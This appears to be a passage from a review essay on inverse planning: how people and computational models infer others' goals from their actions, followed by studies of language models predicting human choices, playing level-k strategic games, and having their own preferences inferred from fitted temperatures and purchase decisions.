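The models' inferences differed most clearly for a path in which the agent wanted a red gem behind two doors. The agent should have collected two other keys, but it used the key it had on the first door, at step 8, and got stuck at the second. The viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it would never get there. The full model's inference was nearly the same. At step 8, the Boltzmann model's probability fell for the red gem and rose for the yellow one, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. An agent that had worked out the value of every position would not have opened that door if it wanted the red gem.

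Similarly, when the agent had stacked the letters as "paer" by step 7, viewers had concluded that it meant "pear", and they remained confident when it corrected the order at step 15. The Boltzmann model favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does.

Alanqary and colleagues tuned each model to fit the human judgements. For the gems, the Boltzmann model fitted best at a temperature of 8, the highest they tried. At that temperature, as in the earlier simulations, each step provides little evidence about the agent's goal. The full model had more parameters to tune, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it did better than the alternatives across most of the parameter settings tried.

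The viewers were right about the goal in both examples, but there is less evidence that they were accurate overall. The paper reports the points they earned, not how often they chose the true goal, and some of the least accurate people were excluded for scoring below a minimum. After each of the last two animations, viewers also said whether the agent had made a mistake. They never reported a mistake when there was none, and they noticed actual mistakes 81% of the time for the gems and 70% for the words. But they identified slips correctly only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake. That may be enough to predict what someone will do next, but a teacher also needs to know whether a pupil who spelled "paer" cannot spell the word or just picked up the wrong block.

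### Thinking up possible goals

These viewers chose among three gems or five words, but in everyday life people have no list of what someone else might want. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the block game without such a list. The agent's goal could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. A hundred people each watched 8 of 16 scenarios, typing in guesses and deleting those they no longer thought likely.

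In the proposed model, the observer uses a shortcut to think of words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to rule out those that do not fit the agent's moves. For example, an observer who sees "ink" may think of "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, the observer can rule out "pink", even though it still completes the letters, because an agent spelling that word would have had no reason to bury the P.

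Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this model with the shortcut alone and with an exact method that applies inverse planning to every possible word. To measure the overlap between two sets of guesses, they added up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a person gives "take" and "make" a probability of 0.5 each and a model gives "take" a probability of 1, the overlap is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33.

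| Model of the observer | Overlap with people | Probability given to the true word | Computing time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut and inverse planning, two candidates | 0.35 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.08 s |
| Inverse planning on every word | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 s |
| Shortcut alone | 0.30–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | Under 0.01 s |

The combined model matched people best, but only by a small margin, and its overlap with their guesses was still below the 0.44 overlap between two halves of the participants. Stronger evidence for inverse planning is that people were considerably more accurate than the shortcut alone in scenarios where the obvious completion would make the agent's moves irrational. However, the researchers excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because the participant never changed their guesses or never deleted any, so the remaining participants may have been better at revising their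 beliefs than people usually are.

People also made mistakes that an observer with unlimited time would avoid. When the word was "chump", most people did not think of it until the last step, because "jump" and "hump" came to mind more easily. The exact method gave "chump" a noticeable probability one pause earlier. In another scenario, the agent's first moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and people held on to these words after later moves made them less likely. The combined model makes similar mistakes when it considers only two words at a time. It matches people partly because it limits the observer's reasoning, whereas Alanqary and colleagues' model limits the reasoning of the agent being watched.

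The model fitting gives some evidence that observers do not imagine another agent's planning in detail. The exact method matched people better when it assumed that the agent had a large planning budget, and slightly worse when it assumed that the agent searched with A*, the guided search in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, rather than a simpler search. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not model others' search in detail when there are so many possible goals. This does not contradict the result with the locked gem, because none of their scenarios was built around a mistake by the agent.

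### How long a choice takes

An observer can learn about someone's thinking from how long she takes to decide. If a friend chooses a film over a hike at once, but hesitates before choosing it over a museum, she probably likes the museum better than the hike, although she picked neither. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, tested whether people make such inferences, using the drift diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between options a and b gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold θ in favour of one of them. On average, the evidence moves at the rate

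μ = β × (u(a) − u(b))

where u(a) and u(b) are the values of the options to her and β is her sensitivity to the difference. Ignoring the noise, she decides after θ / μ seconds. A cautious person has a high threshold, so she decides slowly but makes fewer mistakes.

In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 to 50. Each extra second lowered the rating by 2.9 points, from about 36 at 3 seconds to about 19 at 9 seconds. About one viewer in ten gave the maximum rating regardless of the time.

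In the second experiment, 478 people saw someone quickly choose A over B and slowly choose A over C, then predicted whether that person would choose B or C. On average, they gave C a 58% chance. When B had quickly been chosen over A and C had slowly been chosen over A, they gave B a 65% chance, although the model predicted equal confidence in the two cases. They were more confident, at 72 to 75%, when the choices alone were enough to rank B and C.

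Under the Boltzmann model, an observer of a single choice can estimate only the ratio of reward to temperature. Response times are similarly ambiguous. A five-second decision fits a rate of 2 and a threshold of 10, but also a rate of 0.8 and a threshold of 4, so the person may have a strong preference and be careful, or have a weak preference and be careless. Gates and colleagues therefore told observers which kind of person they were watching.

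An observer who reasons with the drift diffusion model should give more weight to speed when the chooser is cautious. Suppose a cautious person has a threshold of 12 and a careless one has a threshold of 6. If each answers in three seconds instead of nine, the inferred drift rate rises by 2.67 for the cautious person (from 1.33 to 4) but by only 1.33 for the careless one (from 0.67 to 2). An observer who followed two separate rules, "quick people like what they chose" and "careful people like what they chose", would adjust for speed by the same amount in both cases.

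Gates and colleagues tested this in three experiments, each with about 480 people. The table shows how many points each factor added to the inferred preference.

| How observers learned of the choice | Quick answer | Cautious chooser | Additional effect of speed when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video (scale of 0–100) | 4.1 | 11.5 | 2.6 (p = 0.08) |
| Text messages (scale of 0–50) | 10.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 (p = 0.04) |
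| Written story (scale of 0–50) | 4.8 | 9.0 | 0.8 (p = 0.48) |

Speed and caution both mattered every time, but the additional effect was weak or absent. The two separate rules therefore fit the results almost as well as the drift diffusion model did. Some observers may not have believed the description of the chooser, which would also weaken the effect. With the text messages, only 25% of observers correctly identified the careless person in at least three of four trials.

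These experiments show how people interpret hesitation but not whether they interpret it correctly, because the choices were staged and reflected no real preference. In 2024, Bavard and colleagues had people observe "dictators", players who decide alone how to divide money with someone else. Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others* reports that observers learned the dictators' preferences from the options and decision times alone, but predicted best when they also saw the choices. PsyPost's *Decision speed* reports that observers who saw neither the choice nor the time did slightly better than chance, so part of the observers' accuracy came from general assumptions about people.

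A quick decision can also come from a bias. In the drift diffusion model, someone who tends to take whatever is on the right starts closer to the threshold for that side and reaches it sooner, even without preferring the item. Gates and colleagues balanced the sides in their videos and left for later work whether observers can tell such a bias from a preference. The difference would matter for the cake-eater, who may reach for her slice without hesitating because she wants it very much or because she stopped thinking about the choice months ago.

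### Judging how well someone plans

People also judge how well others plan. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Plans or Outcomes*, asked people to rate the intelligence of agents searching a maze for a hidden goal. Because the goal was hidden, an agent's success didn't always reflect the quality of its plan.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of ten squares, eight in a room on the left and two in a room on the right. Each room is five steps from the start, and an agent that reaches a room sees all of it. An agent that goes left first needs 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 steps on average, and one that goes right first needs 13. But if the goal is on the right, the better planner takes 15 steps and the worse one takes 5.

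In three 2021 experiments, people judged intelligence by both the plan's quality and the outcome, and they still judged the plan when they did not see the outcome. Earlier, in *Outcome or Strategy* (2016), Kryven and colleagues found that observers fell into two groups. One group gave credit for decisions that kept the expected cost low, even when the agent was unlucky. The other stayed neutral until they saw the result, then treated a quick success as a sign of intelligence even if it was accidental. People's own abilities partly explain the difference. In *Attributed Intelligence* (2018), Kryven found that less skilled planners were more likely to judge by the outcome, and in the 2021 experiments, the weight people gave to plans and outcomes was related to their capacity for cognitive reflection.

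Whether these ratings are correct depends on what "intelligence" means, but the quality of an agent's plan predicts what it will do in the next maze better than the outcome does. An observer who judges by outcomes could therefore infer the wrong goal. Suppose the woman walks to the door without a key and it happens to be unlocked. An observer who takes her success as a sign of good planning will misjudge her goal if she later walks straight to a locked door.

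### Behaviour without a goal

In all these models, the agent has a goal, but people often see others as acting on a script. Ullman and Bass (2024), in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, give the example of a coffee shop employee who asks whether a customer wants milk. They argue that the customer does not look for the beliefs and desires behind the question, because there are none. In their view, recognising automatic behaviour is a separate inference, which standard theory-of-mind models leave out.

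Their two studies had 4,528 participants in total. In a survey of a representative American sample, people reported that a significant part of their daily interactions involved others acting automatically. In the other study, participants watched short clips from a set of 90 and quickly judged how automatic a person's behaviour was. Their judgements agreed with one another, and differed from judgements of how likeable, interested or engaged the person seemed.

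Observers can agree and still be wrong, because a tired employee who really wants to know about the milk may sound exactly like one who is reciting the question. Ullman and Bass warn that the survey does not measure how often people act automatically, and that participants may forget many routine encounters.

Judging behaviour to be automatic can still affect how people treat someone. *Teaching Without Thinking* (Bass, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) found that American adults noticed when a teacher was teaching by rote and rated such teachers lower on several measures of teaching.

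An observer who detects a script could still use inverse planning, by treating the script as one more kind of planner and weighing it against the others with Bayes' rule. The script would resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which ignores what the agent wants. For a question about milk, that may be the correct explanation. Ullman and Bass also describe a 2016 study by Gershman and colleagues, which used models and experiments to show that people can attribute someone's inefficient behaviour to habit. This explanation allows for the possibility that the habit once served a goal.

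### Predicting from stored examples

Observers might also predict what someone will do by remembering what she did before, without working out how she plans. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, built an observer that works from memory. It stores each situation it has seen, the action taken there and the result. When it has to predict a new action, it retrieves these examples with probabilities that depend on how readily each comes to mind:

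activation = ln(Σ age^(−0.5)) + noise

The sum has one term for each time the observer encountered the example, and "age" is the number of steps since then. An encounter four steps ago adds half as much as an encounter one step ago. The observer averages the results of the retrieved examples and predicts the action with the highest average. Nguyen and Gonzalez used standard values for the decay and the noise instead of fitting them to their data.

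The agents had learned by reinforcement to find the most valuable of four coloured objects in a grid. The observer watched an agent in one grid, then predicted which move it would make first in another grid and which object it would reach. In simple grids, the most valuable object was at most one step further away than the nearest alternative, and in complex grids it was at least four steps further. The memory-based observer predicted the right object 60% of the time in simple grids and 35% in complex ones, where guessing would give 25%.

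Nguyen and Gonzalez then had 198 people watch 20 episodes each and make the same predictions in six new grids. Like the model, people did worse in complex grids, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's. Nguyen and Gonzalez describe both as only above chance. This is the clearest case of a model resembling people when neither is very accurate. The resemblance is limited, since the lack of a significant difference does not show that people and the model made the same errors, and the model had learned from 500 episodes instead of 20.

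Part of the low accuracy comes from how the experiment scored the answers. It counted the object the agent reached as the correct answer, even when the agent reached it by mistake. In complex grids, the agents were more likely to stop at a nearby object of little value. A person who correctly inferred that an agent wanted the blue object would get no credit if the agent mistakenly stopped at the orange one on the way. The scores therefore measure how well people predicted behaviour, including mistakes, and could underestimate how well they understood the agents' goals. Alanqary and colleagues scored their viewers on the true goal, so the figures from the two studies are not comparable.

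The experiment also cannot show that people rely on stored examples, because it did not test an inverse planning model on the same predictions. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) did compare rival accounts of how people infer preferences. Their data supported the account in which observers invert a model of how people decide, over one in which they combine features of the decision directly without such a model. Observers may use memory for familiar people and reason about planning when something unexpected happens, much as the participants in the block game used both a shortcut and inverse planning.

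In another simulation, Nguyen and Gonzalez tested whether the memory-based observer could predict agents with false beliefs. The objects sometimes changed places while an agent visited another part of the grid, and the agent saw the change only if it was within two squares of its preferred object. The observer learned from past episodes that agents that had not seen the change usually went back to the old location, and it predicted this correctly for agents that had learned where to find their object. It failed with agents that moved at random. Because they seldom returned to the old location, the observer treated them as if they had seen the change.

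## Language models as observers and as players

The observers in those experiments were people, and researchers tried to reproduce their judgements with models of planning. A language model can infer what someone wants without a planning model, because it has learned from a large amount of writing about what people want and do. It can also be the agent being observed, for instance when it bargains or shops on someone's behalf. Researchers then have to work out what its choices show about its goals.

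### Predicting and interpreting people's choices

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, gave five language models two tasks. In the first, the model predicted which of two gambles a person would take, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions for 9,831 problems with people's recorded choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability. In the second task, the model saw what someone had chosen and judged how much that person liked one of the items. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

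| Model | Predictions with expected value | Predictions with people's choices | Inferences with people's inferences (candies) | Inferences with people's inferences (electric shocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

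People's choices correlated with the expected-value rule at only 0.48, so the models' predictions overstated how rational people are. GPT-4o's predictions still matched people's choices better than the rule did (0.61 against 0.48), so when they departed from the rule, they tended to depart in the same direction as people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to the choices people had made.

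The second task comes from an experiment on people by Jern and colleagues (2017). Observers rank 47 choices by how strongly each one suggests that the chooser likes item X. Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to a woman, with equal probability, and she follows the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1. If she takes X over one other candy, the probability that X is worth 2 rises from 50% to 62%. If she gives up two other candies for it, the probability rises to 68%. With electric shocks worth −1 or −2 each, choosing X over two others is weaker evidence than choosing it over one. The probability that X is mild rises to 55% instead of 62%, because most people would take one shock over two whatever their strength.

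Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's tendency to treat others as rational. The rankings are weaker evidence than the gambles because they hardly show how much noise an observer allows for. In the example, doubling the temperature changes the percentages but not the order of the choices, so a model could rank choices as people do and still expect many mistakes. The chooser's real tastes are also unknown, so the correlations measure the models' resemblance to people rather than their accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, a test that would have shown directly whether people and models make the same error.

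Liu and colleagues first posted these results in June 2024, so the models they tested are now old. Evidence on later models comes from other tasks. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) tested language models in the guessing game. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they overestimated how logically their human opponents would reason. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick among the models tested, so the tendency continued into 2025, at least when models predict what people will do.

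Language models can also infer a preference that the evidence does not support. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), GPT-4o was told that people had chosen 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas", two invented currencies, and concluded every time that people preferred Tenits. If a unit of each is worth the same, anyone who wants more money would make that choice. The choice rules out a strong preference for Tanas but gives no reason to think that people like Tenits better. An observer who used Bayes' rule would have compared a preference for Tenits with a desire for more money as explanations.

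### Leaving the inference to Bayes' rule

Several hybrid systems use a language model to supply the parts of an inverse planning problem, then solve it with Bayes' rule. They represent the agent's goals explicitly, unlike ROTE, which has a language model write programs that predict actions.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about an agent's taste in restaurants. At each step, GPT-4o estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis, and the system updates the probability of each hypothesis after the agent moves. In the main test, the agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant to a point where it can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open. It then turns back and eats Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. If the Japanese restaurant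 was closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, the agent probably has no strong preference.

| Method | Japanese restaurant closed: probability of Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | Japanese restaurant open: probability of weak or inconsistent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
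| Direct answer | 1.2% | 12.6% |

Gelpí and colleagues also tried two established methods in which a language model repeatedly reviews its own reasoning. The agent first walked towards the Japanese restaurant but ended up at the Chinese one. With both methods, the model became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food and gave too little weight to the agent's initial direction.

The imagined agent in this system has no fixed planner, so how carefully it plans depends on the language model's assumptions. If the language model assumed that the woman at the locked door was a careful planner, it might assign a probability of 0.1 to her going straight to the door if she wanted what was behind it. Bayes' rule would then give that goal a probability of 25%. If the model allowed for her forgetting the lock as often as the observer in the first section did, it would assign 0.58, and the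 goal's probability would be 66%. Bayes' rule cannot correct a language model that expects too much rationality. The restaurant test does not reveal this problem, because the agent's walk makes sense given what it can see.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), the language model builds more of the observer. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions for a scene and writes a formal description of the environment, along with the goals, beliefs and costs that the agent might have. It also converts pictures of the scene into states, from which the system works out the agent's actions. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then infers the agent's mental state. The original method gave the agent a limited search budget. This version uses the Boltzmann model instead, so the agent is noisy and its beliefs agree with what it has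 seen, but it does not stop planning too early.

Ying and colleagues tested the system on scenes with food trucks, an astronaut crossing difficult terrain, and new versions of Doors, Keys and Gems. Some of these used the same pictures with different rules, so that a door needed two keys, or a key opened a door of a different colour. An agent that carries one red key to a red door looks sensible under the original rules but confused if the door needs two keys, so an observer has to combine the written rules with the pictures.

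The system matched people's average judgements better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o or o3 did when Ying and colleagues prompted them directly. Gemini's direct judgements sometimes correlated negatively with people's. The system also did significantly worse when Gemini wrote the formal description and then answered the questions itself, so the Bayesian inference contributed something beyond organising the scene. These comparisons use models from early 2025 and earlier, so they do not show whether current models would still do worse without the Bayesian inference.

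Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used language models only to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. They trained a small model on 1,000 simulated videos of people looking for things in a home. The training first taught it to predict the recorded actions, then to favour effective actions over failed ones. To pass this training on to a much larger model without retraining it, they adjusted the larger model's probabilities:

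P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_trained small(action) ÷ P_untrained small(action)

For example, suppose a person wants milk, and the large model assigns equal probability to them opening the fridge or a cupboard. Training has raised the small model's probability for the fridge from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowered its probability for the cupboard from 0.7 to 0.4. The formula multiplies the large model's probabilities by 2 and 0.57 respectively, which gives 0.78 for the fridge and 0.22 for the cupboard after rescaling them to sum to 1.

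Training makes failed actions less likely, so the imagined person is fairly competent. The system does not represent how far ahead she plans. If someone who wants milk opens the cupboard by mistake, the system could treat this as evidence that she wants something else.

On 600 questions about 134 videos, the system answered 81.3% correctly, an improvement of 4.6% over the best earlier method, while people answered 93.0% correctly. Unaided language models did well on some questions about beliefs, with GPT-4 reaching 94% on one type, but less well on questions about goals. Increasing model size alone helped only modestly. Without the extra training, Llama 3.1 scored 65.2% with 8 billion parameters and 69.4% with 405 billion.

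### Games that separate levels of reasoning

When a language model is a player, researchers often measure how many levels deep it reasons about its opponent, as they do with people. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that some of the games used for this cannot distinguish the levels. Suppose two players divide five apples, and both get nothing if they claim more than five in total. If a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining two, and a level-2 player expects a claim of two and claims three. A player who claims three could therefore be at level 0 or level 2.

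Zhang and Sarkar therefore require every level up to some maximum to choose a different action. In their new game, five players sit in a ring and each asks for between 1 and 20 points. A player receives what she asks for, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than her left-hand neighbour's request, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than her right-hand neighbour's. If level-0 players ask for 20, players at levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 respectively. A model cannot find these numbers by subtracting 3 each time. A level-10 player would ask for 20 again, so the game cannot distinguish levels above 9 from lower ones.

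They also adapted three older games so that each level chooses a different action. In one of them, the 11–20 game, they changed the numbers further so that the standard published answer is no longer the best choice. The prompt either described the opponent's level or showed 30 of the opponent's past actions, from which the model had to infer the level. The table shows how often four language models chose the action one level above the opponent, for opponents at levels 0 to 9.

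| Game | Told the level: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro | Inferring the level: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring game | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors were one level short. Its written reasoning showed that it calculated each best response correctly but took too few steps. In the 11–20 and ring games, it did better when it had to infer the opponent's level than when it was given a description, so its low score with the description does not reflect a limit on how far it can reason. It may have misjudged which level the description called for.

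The models' low scores for inferring the opponent's level may partly result from how the study marked their answers. The opponent's recorded actions were noisy, but the study counted only the best response to the opponent's intended action as correct. In the demand game, two players each ask for 1 to 20 points and get them if the total is at most 20. Otherwise, only the player who asked for less gets points, at 80% of the request. By the study's formula, a level-1 opponent intends to ask for 19 but does so only 41% of the time, and usually asks for less. Against this opponent, a model that allowed for the noise and asked for 15 would earn 10.5 points on average but score zero in the study, while the "correct" request of 18 would earn 5.9 points.

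The same problem could explain an odd result in the modified 11–20 game. Players receive the 50 to 70 points they ask for, plus 24 if they ask for exactly 2 less than the other player. Against a level-9 opponent, who intends to ask for 52, the target reply was 50. In 64 of 80 trials, the models instead asked for 70, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 choice. But in the least noisy condition, under their formula, the opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time. A request for 50 then earns 50 + 0.76 × 24 = 68.2 points on average, less than the guaranteed 70. An observer who sees only the request cannot tell whether the models abandoned their reasoning at the last step or chose the better reply.

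Zhang and Sarkar also examined whether the models explicitly considered what the opponent expected of them. All four models were more accurate when they did. Qwen 3.6, for example, chose the right level in 29.6% of those trials and 12.4% of the others. The researchers did not make the models reason this way, so easier trials may have led to both the reasoning and the correct answers.

### What a fitted temperature measures

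Researchers also summarise a language model's play by fitting a temperature with quantal response equilibrium, and treat a low temperature as a sign of rationality. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their earlier study of this kind, which covered 1,855 games between seven models. They withdrew several of its main claims and concluded that the fitted temperature does not measure a model's rationality.

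The temperature that an observer infers from a language model's choices depends partly on the model's sampling temperature. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a lower sampling temperature makes the software favour the likelier words more strongly. Suppose a model answers with a single word to choose between two options that differ by 2 points. At a sampling temperature of 1, it picks the better option 88% of the time, and an observer using the Boltzmann model would infer a temperature of 1. If the provider lowers the sampling temperature to 0.5, the model picks the better option 98% of the time and the inferred temperature falls to 0.5, although the model itself has not changed.

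If the model reasons before it answers, the sampling temperature affects every word of the reasoning, so the observer cannot remove its effect by simple division. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran all their games at a nominal temperature of 1. This keeps the temperature constant but does not separate its effect from the model's preferences. They say that separating the two would require access to the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

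The unit of payment also affects the fitted temperature, as it does with human players. If the prompt gives the difference between the options as 200 cents instead of 2 dollars, and the model still picks the better one 88% of the time, the temperature rises from 1 to 100. Dividing the temperature by the range of payoffs removes the effect of the unit, but the result still depends on whether the payoffs influence the model's choices at all.

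The estimate also requires the right payoffs. In the audit's main game, each player privately sees a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, a player caught bluffing loses 4, and a player who wrongly accuses the other of bluffing loses 2. Pechon-Elkins and Chun instead fitted the temperature using a formula that based payoffs on the number each player claimed, a rule left over from an earlier description of the game. They disclose this and treat the result only as a summary of how closely choices follow the formula. Even for that purpose, a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any version of quantal response equilibrium they tried.

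Some of the recorded choices were defaults filled in by the program that read the models' responses. The software cut off each response after 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and some reasoning models used them all before giving an answer. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, the program recorded an empty response as a betrayal. This happened in 1,498 of 1,920 records for the model Kimi K2. The first version of the study had described this model's betrayals as strategic. Among real responses from all the models, the cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95%.

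### From a model's choices to its goals

The prompt alone defines the points that a language model earns in these games. Fitting a temperature to those points assumes that the model is trying to earn them. If the model avoids bluffing because it has learned to be honest, this will appear in the fit as noise or as a different level of strategic skill. To identify such a goal, an observer has to check whether the behaviour persists when the situation changes.

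Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested this by describing the bluffing game in three ways. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had a number of 3 or less, it bluffed about 59% of the time under every description. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt told a story about claims and challenges, but 65 to 67% of the time when the prompt described the game formally or listed only the payoffs. An observer who saw only the story version might conclude that GPT-4o-mini dislikes deception.

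The story version was the only one that used the word "bluff" and the only one that did not display the range of permitted claims each round. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have avoided an action that the prompt called bluffing, or it may have failed to account for how much it could exaggerate. A researcher could separate these explanations with four prompts that include the word, the displayed range, both, or neither. If only the display mattered, the low rate of bluffing would look more like a failure of attention than a preference for honesty. If only the word mattered, the model might prefer not to bluff, though it could also be following a learned association with the word.

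In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found that context similarly affected how 12 language models chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The prompts described the purchase either as practical, such as replacing something worn out, or as a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt described the purchase as a pleasure.

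This could mean that the context changes how much weight a model gives to price and quality, as one theory says it does in people. But the context could also raise the model's log-odds of choosing the premium option by the same amount at every price. Suppose those log-odds fall by 1 for every $10 of extra cost. If the premium option costs $20 more, halving the weight on price raises the log-odds by 1, and so does a fixed bonus of 1. If it costs $40 more, halving the weight raises them by 2, while the bonus still adds 1. An observer therefore has to vary the price difference to tell these explanations apart.

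Sun and colleagues varied both price and quality for the ten models whose word probabilities they could read. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed the pattern expected of people, who are expected to put less weight on price and more on quality when buying for pleasure. All ten models still responded sensibly to price and quality. Doubling the premium option's relative price lowered its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised that share by 44 points.

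The models' choices therefore consistently favour lower prices and higher quality, but an observer cannot infer from them a single exchange rate between the two that holds across contexts. Even a richer model of the chooser may not reveal one. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted risky choices with a four-parameter version of prospect theory, which describes how people distort gains, losses and probabilities. The fitted version predicted the choices of advanced conversational models considerably less well than those of reasoning models. Someone who wants a shopping assistant to respect her budget would learn more by testing it on several differently worded requests with the same products and prices than by estimating its preferences from one request.
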